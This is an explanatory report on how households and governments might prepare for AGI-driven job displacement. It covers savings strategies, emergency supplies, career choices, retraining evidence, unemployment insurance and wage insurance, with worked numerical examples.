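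The comparison with storms has limits. People in a flood zone can often remember the last flood, and a family that drives inland is safer. Nobody has lived through AGI, and under fast automation there may be no safe occupation to move to.

### What AI courses can teach

AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to use it sensibly and judge what it produces. Courses typically explain how the models work and how to write instructions for them, check their answers and recognise fakes.

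Advice on recognising fakes goes out of date fastest. Counting fingers in a suspicious photograph or looking for spelling mistakes in an email worked only while fakes were poor. A rule that doesn't depend on spotting flaws lasts longer. If a caller who sounds like a grandson asks for money, the grandparent can hang up and ring the grandson's usual number. This works however good the imitation is, and it takes about a minute to teach.

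It is harder to teach people when to distrust an AI system's advice. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) reviews several experiments, including one in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays using diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. The wrong advice made them less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert. A short course is unlikely to protect patients from bad advice if medical training doesn't protect doctors from it.

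Changing the software may work better. In another experiment, with 199 participants, some interfaces made people think harder about a problem before relying on the AI's recommendation. These people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw an explanation alongside the recommendation, but they liked the software less, which gives companies a reason not to sell it.

Liu and colleagues propose turning the same idea into a lesson. Students would write down their own answer, look at the AI's, which would sometimes contain a plausible error, and explain any change of mind. The proposal is sensible, but an experiment on software doesn't show that the habit would last when students went back to ordinary chatbots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal evidence specific to AI is still emerging.

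The closest evidence on whether training lasts comes from courses in psychological resilience, the ability to keep working towards a goal under stress. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 groups of workers, in which such courses had an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. That would put the average trained worker ahead of about 58% of untrained workers, compared with 50% if the courses had no effect. At later follow-ups the effect had shrunk to 0.07, or about 53%. School programmes had a similarly small effect, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. If the effects of AI courses last no longer, people would need regular practice with updated material to retain what they learn.

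The European Union has tried to make AI literacy a legal duty. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that supply or use AI systems to take steps to ensure their staff understand those systems well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments should instead encourage companies to do this. Both versions are aimed at people who deal with AI at work, so neither would do much for a pensioner who gets a call that uses a cloned voice.

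AI literacy can help people avoid fraud and bad advice, and judge what politicians and companies promise about AI. These benefits are worth having in all four futures, and one person's caution does not make anyone else worse off. But even an excellent course would not raise the maximum wage of a bookkeeper whose work a machine can do.

### What warnings cost

Even accurate warnings can do harm. In the thesis on self-driving vehicles, households' spending on alcohol and tobacco changed in ways consistent with greater anxiety about automation. This evidence is indirect, but drivers may have to live with the threat for years before any self-driving truck replaces them.

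Warnings might also make people give up. In April 2024, Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, asked 2,053 Americans whether the country's future looked bleak and its problems impossible to overcome. According to a post for the Center for Political Studies, motivation to vote was about 10% lower among the most pessimistic third, and pessimists also took part less in campaigns and rallies. The survey wasn't specifically about AI, and it can't show that pessimism caused the difference, since people who already feel ignored by politicians might be both gloomier and less inclined to vote. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with warnings that don't tell people what they can do.

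There is less support for another common worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI. Reading about future catastrophes made people more concerned about them, but they still worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation.

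Forecasters can also lose credibility. Some of Menon and Zhang's participants read in March 2024 that AI would threaten jobs such as teaching and nursing by 2026. As 2026 ends, schools and hospitals still employ many teachers and nurses. Someone who remembers the forecast might pay less attention to the next one, even though AI has advanced very quickly since 2024. Estimates of job losses also vary widely. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job website, tested how people respond to expert figures by telling one group that AI would replace 14% of jobs and another that it would replace 47%, both numbers taken from earlier studies.

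A false alarm does the most harm to the people who act on it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and a medical student who had avoided the field because of this prediction would have missed a well-paid career. A student who expected AI to change radiology without ending it could have entered the field and learned to work with the software.

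## What households can do for themselves

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some of the fullest personal advice in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024). He recommends getting to know people who follow AI closely, saving a lot, considering long-term debt at fixed rates, and becoming a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. He also suggests living outside big cities and prioritising goals with a deadline, such as immigrating or getting promoted.

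Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the technology will very likely kill everyone unless people solve some extremely difficult problems. Yet his advice is more conventional than Todd's. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he tells readers to keep saving, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, have children and stay flexible. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a month at most.

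### Saving more or spending sooner

Both men would save, but *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many people who expect AGI soon see no point in a pension. This is the argument from irrelevance applied to money. If AGI will leave everyone either rich or dead, it is better to spend money on a holiday now than to save it for 2045.

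This works only if those two outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen, and there are others:

| What happens | What $5,000 saved now does later | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI comes late or changes little | Pays for emergencies and old age as usual | Save |
| Wages collapse, property rights hold and public support is thin | Pays for food and rent | Save |
| Wages collapse but everyone gets a generous income | Adds a little comfort | Spend |
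| Private savings lose their value or legal protection | Nothing | Spend |
| AI kills everyone | Nothing | Spend |

Someone who thinks the last three outcomes are likely could still sensibly save. Saving needlessly might mean missing a holiday, which is a much smaller loss than the home a family could lose if its wages stopped after it had spent the money.

Todd argued in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) that people should plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference. The blogger Jeff Kaufman reasons in much the same way in *Personal AI Planning*. He expects very capable AI to leave people either rich or dead no matter how much they saved, so he prepares for a world in which AI matters only about as much as the internet has. Todd takes the possibility that money will still matter after AGI more seriously than Kaufman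 does.

A formula based on work by the economist Robert Merton gives a rough idea of how much faster to spend if money might stop mattering. The extra share of their wealth that a person should spend each year is

yearly chance that money stops mattering ÷ aversion to risk

With a 6% chance each year and an aversion of 3, a common value in economics, the adjustment is 2%. Someone living on savings of $300,000 would spend an extra $6,000 a year, even though a 6% yearly chance adds up to about 46% over ten years. Todd mentioned the same approach on the podcast and put the adjustment at 1% or 2%.

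*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a bigger cut. Readers would estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. At a 60% chance, $500 a month becomes $300. The rule is easy to use, but it treats savings as worthless once AGI arrives, which is also when wages may fall. The post partly allows for this by saying that the right amount may be somewhat higher, and by making an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, which could cover a large part of the office workforce.

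### What savings might be worth after AGI

If AGI arrives, Todd expects an enormous investment boom as companies build data centres and robots. Capital would be scarce for a while, so money invested now might grow a hundredfold or more. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, suggests returns of 10 to 100 times and says the stock market doesn't seem to be pricing this in.

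If the market has missed this, either many professional investors are wrong or the forecasts are. A household also can't count on owning the right companies, and its shares might halve in value in the same year its main earner loses a job. Money needed for rent should stay in cash, whatever shares may do later. Mowshowitz objects that buying shares in AI companies gives them more money to speed up AI, though he makes an exception for most of the biggest technology firms because they already have all the cash they need.

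Investments also keep their value only if governments and courts still enforce ownership. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that money will buy results more easily than ever once machines can replace workers. Some readers replied that saving for that world is still a bad strategy, because a tiny sum would buy material comfort if goods became extremely cheap. Others thought the way property rights are defined and enforced might change radically. The author answered that the main point was that governments would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed, not that individuals should save.

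Cheap goods wouldn't necessarily mean cheap housing, since nobody can manufacture more land in a city. A family that owns its home would be better protected than one that rents, which is one argument for a mortgage. Another is that a fixed-rate loan becomes a bargain if interest rates rise. A family that borrowed $200,000 at 5% pays about $10,000 a year in interest, and would still pay that if rates rose to 12%, when a new borrower would pay about $24,000 a year on the same amount.

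The family could lose its wages before it has repaid the loan. Mowshowitz therefore advises against other large debts, and notes that borrowing until 2033 gives people little extra to spend if they intend to repay the money.

### How long a year's savings take

Suppose a household spends $4,000 a month, has $8,000 saved and adds $500 a month. A year's spending is $48,000, so the household needs another $40,000:

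$40,000 ÷ $500 = 80 months

If the household starts saving in December 2026, it will reach its target in August 2033. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. At the end of 2028, the household would have $20,000, enough for five months. Interest at 4% would shorten the 80 months of saving to 68, but rising prices would offset much of the gain.

A household that spends less can save more and also needs less in savings. If it cut its spending by $500 a month, it would save $1,000 a month, and its target would fall to $42,000, which it would reach in 34 months. If it earned an extra $500 a month instead, it would take 40 months to reach its original target. Pay might also rise before it falls. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Todd told Qureshi (2026) about a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI and crash only years later. If that happened, people would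 have a few very good years in which to save.

The household can reach a smaller target much sooner. It would have three months' spending, $12,000, after only eight months.

Even this household starts out better off than most. In October 2025 only 38% of American adults could have met an unexpected expense of $5,000 or more from savings, according to the Federal Reserve's yearly survey of household finances (2026). Fifty-five percent had set aside three months' expenses, so a year's reserve must be rarer still. Another 15% could have covered three months' expenses by borrowing, selling something or using other savings, and 30% couldn't have covered them at all.

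| Group | Adults with three months' expenses set aside |
| --- | --- |
| Family income under $25,000 | 21% |
| Family income $25,000–$49,999 | 39% |
| Family income $50,000–$99,999 | 55% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 75% |
| Aged 18–29 | 37% |
| Aged 60 or over | 71% |

Some people have more to fall back on than these figures suggest. The Federal Reserve found that 61% of adults had a tax-advantaged retirement account. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty such an account early for a 10% penalty plus the tax due, so it can serve as a last reserve. But 30% of adults rarely or never have money left at the end of the month, so advice to save more is of little use to them.

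### A savings race

An emergency fund helps a household however much other people save, but not everyone can own a larger share of the AI economy than others do. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what would happen if everybody saved to get that larger share.

In the model, transformative AI arrives on an unknown date, and machines then replace all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it goes to whichever households control the AI. How much each household controls depends on its wealth on the day AI arrives:

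household's share of AI labour ∝ (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

Lambda (λ) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If it is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more, and if it is 2, 21% more. Because the total is fixed, a larger share for one household leaves less for the others. AI also raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

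Maresca calculated interest rates using two sets of forecasts for the date, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. These are the rates for a one-year loan in the first year, before AI has arrived:

| λ | With Cotra's forecast | With Metaculus's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
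| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because owning capital, such as a machine or a building, gives people a larger share of future AI labour, whereas lending earns them only interest. People therefore won't lend unless the interest makes up for missing out on that larger share. Meanwhile, the extra saving pays for more machines and buildings, so each one earns less than before.

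With λ at 1, people begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. The household that spends $4,000 a month and saves $500 would have to live on $900. Maresca calls these rates extreme and expects limits on borrowing and differing beliefs about AI to moderate them. The rates also depend on everyone believing the forecasts. Chapleau and colleagues found that real workers who fear losing their jobs to AI don't seem to save more.

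Every household in the model starts with the same wealth and saves the same amount, so none gains a larger share of AI labour despite spending less for years. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. In reality the rich could save far more than the poor, so a race to save would probably widen the gap between them.

The model also helps explain the dispute over saving and spending. When λ is 0, people at first spend more than the economy produces because, like the people who would skip their pensions, they expect to be richer later. When λ is 1 or more, they save as much as they can tolerate. So a household's best choice depends heavily on whether its country will share the income from AI equally or according to wealth, which governments can influence but a household can't determine by saving.

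### Supplies for short disruptions

AI could also disrupt daily life without taking anyone's job. A cyberattack might stop card payments for several days, or an engineered disease might keep people at home for weeks. The best preparations for such events are cheap and work whatever the cause:

- enough cash for a few days' food and fuel
- two weeks of food, drinking water and regular medicines, with a torch and a battery radio
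- copies of important documents and family photographs on a drive that isn't connected to the internet
- a different password for every account, and a second proof of identity for email and banking
- a family rule to ring back on a known number before sending anyone money

An extra $10 of tinned food a week adds up to $260 in six months. It makes sense to buy supplies before any alarm, when shops can restock, because stocking up during a shortage leaves less for the neighbours.

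Account security and ringing back are worth the trouble even if AI never improves again. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same survey reports that 20% of American adults experienced financial fraud or a scam in 2025. Fraud that didn't involve credit cards totaled an estimated $100 billion, of which consumers bore $56 billion. Among adults with incomes below $50,000, the median loss was $400, and four in ten of them couldn't have covered a $100 emergency from savings.

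Two weeks of supplies won't get a family through months without electricity, and they won't replace a lost wage. Todd's suggestion of living away from cities might help in a war or an epidemic, but most people can't afford a second home, and moving away can mean leaving the job and friends a family would rely on.

### Study and work when nobody knows the date

People choosing a course or a career have to commit before they know how quickly AI will spread. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd described three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest. He recommends skills that AI will find hard to automate fully, such as complex physical work, dealing with people and judgement in messy situations. He also favours work that makes AI more useful, and work that customers would buy much more of if it were cheaper, which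 is true of healthcare but not of tax preparation.

Todd points out that partial automation can help workers for a long time. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. The number fell only when smartphones brought online banking. A career that lasts 20 years and then shrinks may still be a good choice if the worker notices the decline in time. Todd therefore advises moving to whatever skills are most valuable at the time rather than looking for one that is safe forever.

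He also disagrees with telling students who could become consultants to train as plumbers, because consultants still earn much more. Suppose a consultant's pay starts at $90,000 and falls by 5% a year, while a plumber's starts at $60,000 and rises by 3% a year. They would earn the same after five years, by which time the consultant would have made about $89,000 more in total.

This argument is weaker if pay doesn't fall smoothly, and it may not. Firms may stop hiring beginners, as happened to the young men who would once have worked in American factories. A student who never gets the first consulting job earns none of the $89,000. Todd accepts that someone undecided between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to choose the trade, though robots may eventually do that work too. If enough people follow this advice, plumbers' pay will also fall.

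Advice about particular skills goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz recommended learning to code over most other things. AI agents now write and test programs, although Todd said that engineers who review AI's code were busier than ever. A student can reduce the risk by choosing a broad subject, getting paid experience early and avoiding large loans. If two courses are otherwise similar, one that gives a usable qualification after two years is safer than one that gives nothing until the sixth.

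Advisers also disagree about having children. On the podcast, Todd said that people who would be about equally happy to start a family now or in five years might wait, to prepare and see how AI turns out. Mowshowitz tells nearly everyone not to let AI deter them. People who wait because they expect better fertility treatment can't undo that decision if the treatment doesn't come in time, and it may not.

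### What still works if everyone does it

In *A letter to our kids on handling the coming hurricane of change*, VandeHei (2026) tells young people to "out-hustle your peers" by applying for more jobs and getting to the office before them. That may work for one reader, but the advantage disappears if everyone does it. VandeHei also recommends writing clearly and learning fast. Part of the value of these skills also comes from being ahead of others, but they make people better at their work, so some of the benefit remains when everyone has them.

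Much other advice fails because few people can follow it. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a guide for general readers, describes some of it as "aimed at a tiny elite", such as the suggestion to get a job at a leading AI laboratory. Changing citizenship is nearly as impractical. Todd said on the podcast that he wasn't moving to the United States himself, because the personal sacrifice would be too great. If hundreds of millions of people moved there, each citizen's share of any AI wealth would be much smaller.

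Judged by the four tests for a preparation, the main pieces of advice compare as follows:

| Step | Who can take it | If everyone took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure accounts and ring callers back | Nearly everyone | It would work better, because fraud would pay less |
| Two weeks' supplies | Most households, bought gradually | It would still work |
| Three months' cash | Most households, though about three in ten are far from it | It would still work, if people built it up slowly |
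| A year's spending | Mainly the well-off, or people with many years to save | It would still work, if people built it up slowly |
| Shares bought to get ahead in an AI economy | People with spare money | Much of the advantage would cancel out |
| Broad skills and early experience | Many students, fewer older workers | Part of the benefit would remain |
| More job applications than other people | Anyone with the time | The advantage would disappear |
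| Citizenship of a country rich in AI | Very few | Each person's share would shrink |

Households have to build up cash slowly because one family's spending pays another family's wages. If every household suddenly cut its spending by $500 a month, shops and restaurants would lay people off, and some families would need their emergency funds before they had finished building them.

A household with no money left at the end of the month can still secure its accounts and agree to ring callers back. It can also find out which benefits it would qualify for if its wages stopped, and keep the papers for a claim in one place. Doing this costs nothing and could bring the first payment weeks sooner.

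## Retraining and income protection for displaced workers

A household with its documents ready can claim benefits sooner, but those benefits may replace only a small part of the income lost with a job. Much of that loss comes from lower pay after the person returns to work.

### What losing a job costs

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had spent at least six years with a firm and left when it got into trouble. In the long run these workers earned about 25% less per year than they would have if they had kept their jobs. For a payroll clerk on $48,000, that would be a loss of $12,000 a year.

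In a 2011 study, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up such losses over the 20 years after American men lost established jobs in mass layoffs. The average loss equaled 1.4 years of earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone on the clerk's pay, that is roughly $67,000 and $134,000 respectively.

This matters for AI because employers seem to do much of their automating during recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research finding that up to 90% of automation-related job losses come in the first year of a recession. If AI follows the same pattern, many of the people it displaces will be looking for work when losing a job costs workers the most.

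Some displaced workers lose far more than others, according to the evidence reviewed in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026). In one American study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. In another study, people who moved to a more skilled job were earning as much within seven years as they would have had they not been displaced, while those who moved to a less skilled job never caught up. The evidence on education is mixed. One study found that wages fell by 20% after displacement for graduates and by only 3% for high school dropouts, but another found smaller losses among the better educated.

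### What AI had done to employment by 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They matched payroll records from ADP with measures of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. Among workers aged 22 to 25, they found that employment in the most exposed occupations fell relative to the least exposed ones, by 13% in the first version of their paper, from August 2025, and by 16% in a revision that November. Employment among older workers in the same occupations changed little.

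Several researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose study is described in a Brookings research review, found that advertised jobs in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, using a public survey instead of payroll records, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that the decline among young workers started immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for many firms to have reorganised their work around it.

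Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer the point about interest rates. Their result holds when they control for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze can't explain it. But a firm that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic might stop hiring them while still hiring everyone else, which would produce much the same pattern in payroll records.

There was little sign of wider disruption. According to the Brookings review, the mix of jobs Americans hold had changed over three years at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Overall unemployment was still low in June 2026, when Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reported that economists had not agreed on how AI had affected jobs so far.

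Companies' explanations for their layoffs don't prove that AI caused them. Meta dismissed about 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI, but a chief executive who over-hired has a reason to prefer that explanation. Hiring plans may be a better guide. In 2026 surveys, 55% of business leaders expected less entry-level hiring.

AI had probably not caused mass displacement by the middle of 2026, though it may have kept some young people from getting a first job. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of these studies describe what employers did with the models of 2023 to 2025, when fewer than one in five American firms used AI at all. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who are never hired.

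### Which workers could cope

Manning and Aguirre set out to measure how well different workers would manage if they were displaced. Their index of adaptive capacity covers 356 occupations and about 96% of American workers. It combines:

- the savings a typical worker in the occupation can get at quickly, minus unsecured debts and leaving out homes, businesses and cars
- how closely the occupation's skills match those that other occupations need, with more weight on large and growing ones
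- how many jobs there are per square mile in the places where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it

For each component, Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations an occupation lies above or below the average. They average the four results with equal weight and convert the average to a rank from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 75% of American workers. Secretaries score 0.14 and information security analysts 0.97.

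In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then compare these scores with AI exposure. About 37.1 million people work in the most exposed quarter of jobs, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Software developers and financial analysts, for example, are highly exposed but tend to have savings and live in cities with many employers. Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. General office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries (1.7 million) make up more than two-thirds of this group, and 86% of the group are women. The group's share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

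The 26.5 million figure is easy to overinterpret because the index only ranks workers against each other. Half of all workers are above the median however bad the job market gets. If AI made it twice as hard for everyone to find a job, no score would change.

The measure of skills has a similar blind spot. It is an average of how similar an occupation is to each of the others:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × growth factor) ÷ sum of (jobs × growth factor)

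The growth factor is 1 for an occupation officially projected to stay the same size and 0.2 for one projected to lose 80% of its jobs. Suppose a payroll clerk could move into only two occupations, each with 100,000 jobs: hospital administration, with a similarity of 0.9, and care work, with a similarity of 0.5. If neither is projected to grow or shrink, the clerk's transferability is 0.70. If only hospital administration is projected to lose 80% of its jobs, the figure correctly drops to 0.57. But if both are projected to lose 80%, the growth factors cancel out and the figure returns to 0.70, even though 160,000 of the 200,000 jobs are projected to disappear.

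The index therefore assumes that other jobs remain, as Manning and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their evidence comes from people who lost a job while related occupations were stable, and they write that if AI affects several related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' own characteristics. Their exposure measure is also based on what models of GPT-4's generation could do, and the agents of late 2026 can do much more. The index seems a sensible way to decide whom to help first if AI spreads slowly. If automation is fast, a software developer's high score might mean little more than that their savings will last longer.

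### What retraining has achieved

Governments have offered retraining to displaced workers for decades. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than people who don't, so the most useful evidence comes from randomized trials.

The US Department of Labor ran the largest such trial of its own job centres, in 28 areas across the country, and published the main results in 2017. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also see a counsellor who helped them plan their search, and a third could get that help plus money for a course. Over 30 months, access to a counsellor raised earnings by 7% to 20%, depending on the data used. The offer of money for training produced no measurable further gain. The courses may still have helped, since many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time to recover from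 months out of work.

Results were better for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for people who had lost their jobs to imports. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so getting help depended partly on luck. Benjamin Hyman used this to compare similar workers. Those who got the help gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year.

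It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the courses. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of the programme's trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. Hyman found that workers in the worst-hit regions became more likely to change industry or move to a better job market, and some may have needed only an income while they did so.

The largest gains come from sector-based programmes, which work closely with employers in one industry to train people for particular jobs there. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that earnings rose by between just over a tenth and about a third, and that much of the gain lasted. Earnings rose mainly because people moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and only partly because more of them found work. The programmes also screened applicants,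 taught punctuality and interview skills alongside the trade, and helped with problems such as childcare.

Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former US senator, argue that earlier programmes did little for the people they were supposed to help and raised costs for everyone else. The Labor Department's trial gives this view some support, but only on funding for courses. Hyman's results and the sector-based trials are evidence against it, though nearly all of the sector-based trials enrolled low-paid workers, many of them young, and a 55-year-old office manager might gain much less.

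### Why good programmes stay small

Even if sector-based training works well, it can't be offered to every displaced worker on the same terms, because the programmes take only the applicants they think will finish. Their staff also spend years getting to know local employers, and a new centre would start without those contacts.

The number of vacancies sets a harder limit on retraining. Suppose hospitals in a city hire 400 medical technicians a year. A programme that trains 100 people can place nearly all of them. If it trained 1,000, at least 600 would have to look for other work, even if trainees filled every vacancy in the city. A trial of the small programme wouldn't reveal this, because it compares trainees only with applicants who were turned away.

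An experiment in France did measure the effects on people outside the programme. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who got intensive help with finding work. They reported in 2013 that some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, particularly where the job market was weak. Where that happens, the benefit is partly a positional advantage, which fails one of the four tests for a preparation. Retraining adds most when employers are short of workers. Brookings suggests retraining people for skilled nursing and the building trades, which have had shortages for years.

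The United States also spends little on training as a share of its economy compared with other rich countries. Tom Perez, a former labour secretary, popularised the phrase "train-and-pray" for courses with no job at the end. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws on the failures of trade adjustment aid to argue that help for people displaced by AI has to match the size of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers some choice.

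### When AI takes the new job too

Even a good course can lead to a job that AI soon takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payroll clerk spends a year learning IT support. The fees are $6,000 and the clerk gives up $30,000 in wages from the job they could have taken instead, so the course costs $36,000. Afterwards the clerk earns $9,000 a year more than that job would have paid.

| How long the new job lasts | Total extra pay | Gain or loss after the cost of the course |
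| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $27,000 | −$9,000 |
| 4 years | $36,000 | $0 |
| 10 years | $90,000 | $54,000 |

If the job is equally likely to last three years or ten, the course is still worth $22,500 on average. But a clerk who borrows the money bears the risk that the job will last only three years, which is a good reason for the public to pay for the course and for living costs during it. Shorter courses carry less risk. A three-month course that cost $9,000 and raised pay by only $4,500 a year would pay for itself in two years.

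Among the trials that Katz and co-authors reviewed, a New York programme that trained people for IT jobs produced some of the largest gains, but Manning and Aguirre now list computer support among the occupations highly exposed to AI. A programme designed around good jobs in 2015 could therefore be steering people towards the wrong ones in 2027, and because trials take years to run, they would give little warning.

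### What unemployment insurance covers

Unemployment insurance is supposed to replace part of a displaced worker's lost wage while they train or look for work. In the United States, employers pay a tax for it and each state sets its own benefits. Workers typically get about half of their former pay, up to a limit. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*).

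For the payroll clerk, half pay for 26 weeks comes to $12,000, about one year of the long-run loss that Jacobson and his co-authors measured. Florida pays at most $275 a week for up to 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. The maximum total is $3,300, which would not cover one month for a household that needs $4,000 a month.

Many unemployed Americans receive no unemployment insurance. The share who do is close to a record low, and some states, including Kentucky and Iowa, have cut the number of weeks they pay. Some people never apply, and most new graduates don't qualify because they haven't worked long enough. Young people starting out are also the group with the most evidence of jobs already lost to AI, so the workers who may need the insurance first often can't get it.

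Critics of more generous benefits often object that people take longer to find work when they are paid while looking. Solon and Gramm warn that such help could leave millions of workers idle. *Resilient by Design*, which proposes insurance for people displaced by AI, argues that these effects are generally limited and would matter less if jobs became permanently scarce. In that case, people would be out of work because there were too few jobs, regardless of the size of the benefit.

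There is only weak evidence that unemployment benefits lead to better jobs by giving people longer to search, as supporters sometimes claim. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study in which nine extra weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, and a German one in which longer benefits lowered it. A stronger argument for benefits is that they help people pay their bills. Even in Denmark, where benefits are generous, households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the income they had lost.

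Proposals also differ on who should qualify. *Resilient by Design* would give extended benefits, retraining and wage insurance to workers displaced by AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would protect people who lose a job for any reason. The second approach seems better because it is hard to show that AI caused a particular layoff. If a small accounting firm closes because its clients now use an AI model, its bookkeepers have been displaced by AI, even though nobody at the firm used it. Trade Adjustment Assistance required proof that imports were to blame, and an official had to investigate before anyone got help. Employers could also decide whether to blame AI for a layoff based on whether that explanation would help or embarrass them.

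More money for unemployment insurance would not be enough if the lost jobs don't come back. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread displacement would require other policies as well.

Some countries try to prevent layoffs. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, a firm short of orders cuts its employees' hours and the state replaces part of their lost pay. AI Frontiers credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. It worked because orders recovered, but if AI permanently takes over payroll work, paying a firm to keep its payroll clerks on short hours only delays their search for other work.

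### How wage insurance works

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds a job, which is when the long-run loss of pay begins. Wage insurance covers part of that loss. Suppose the payroll clerk, who used to earn $48,000, takes a job as a receptionist at $36,000. A scheme that pays half the difference would add $6,000 a year and bring the clerk's income to $42,000.

| | Old job | Unemployed on half pay | New job alone | New job with wage insurance |
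| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income at a yearly rate | $48,000 | $24,000 | $36,000 | $42,000 |

Because the payment starts only when the clerk is back at work, it rewards taking a job. Robert Litan, an economist who has long argued for the idea, made this point in 2015. A Brookings release (2016) quotes him as saying that wage insurance gets workers "back on a new earnings path quickly" while cushioning the fall in pay. He also thought it could appeal to both parties, since it is cheap and helps people who help themselves. Litan's later *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a version for workers whom AI disrupts and estimates its cost.

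The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. For workers over 50 on modest pay, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered up to half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022.

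Costs depend mainly on how many people claim and how far their pay falls. At $6,000 a year each, a million claimants would cost $6 billion a year. If all 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre class as most vulnerable claimed for two years, the total would be about $73 billion before counting any savings.

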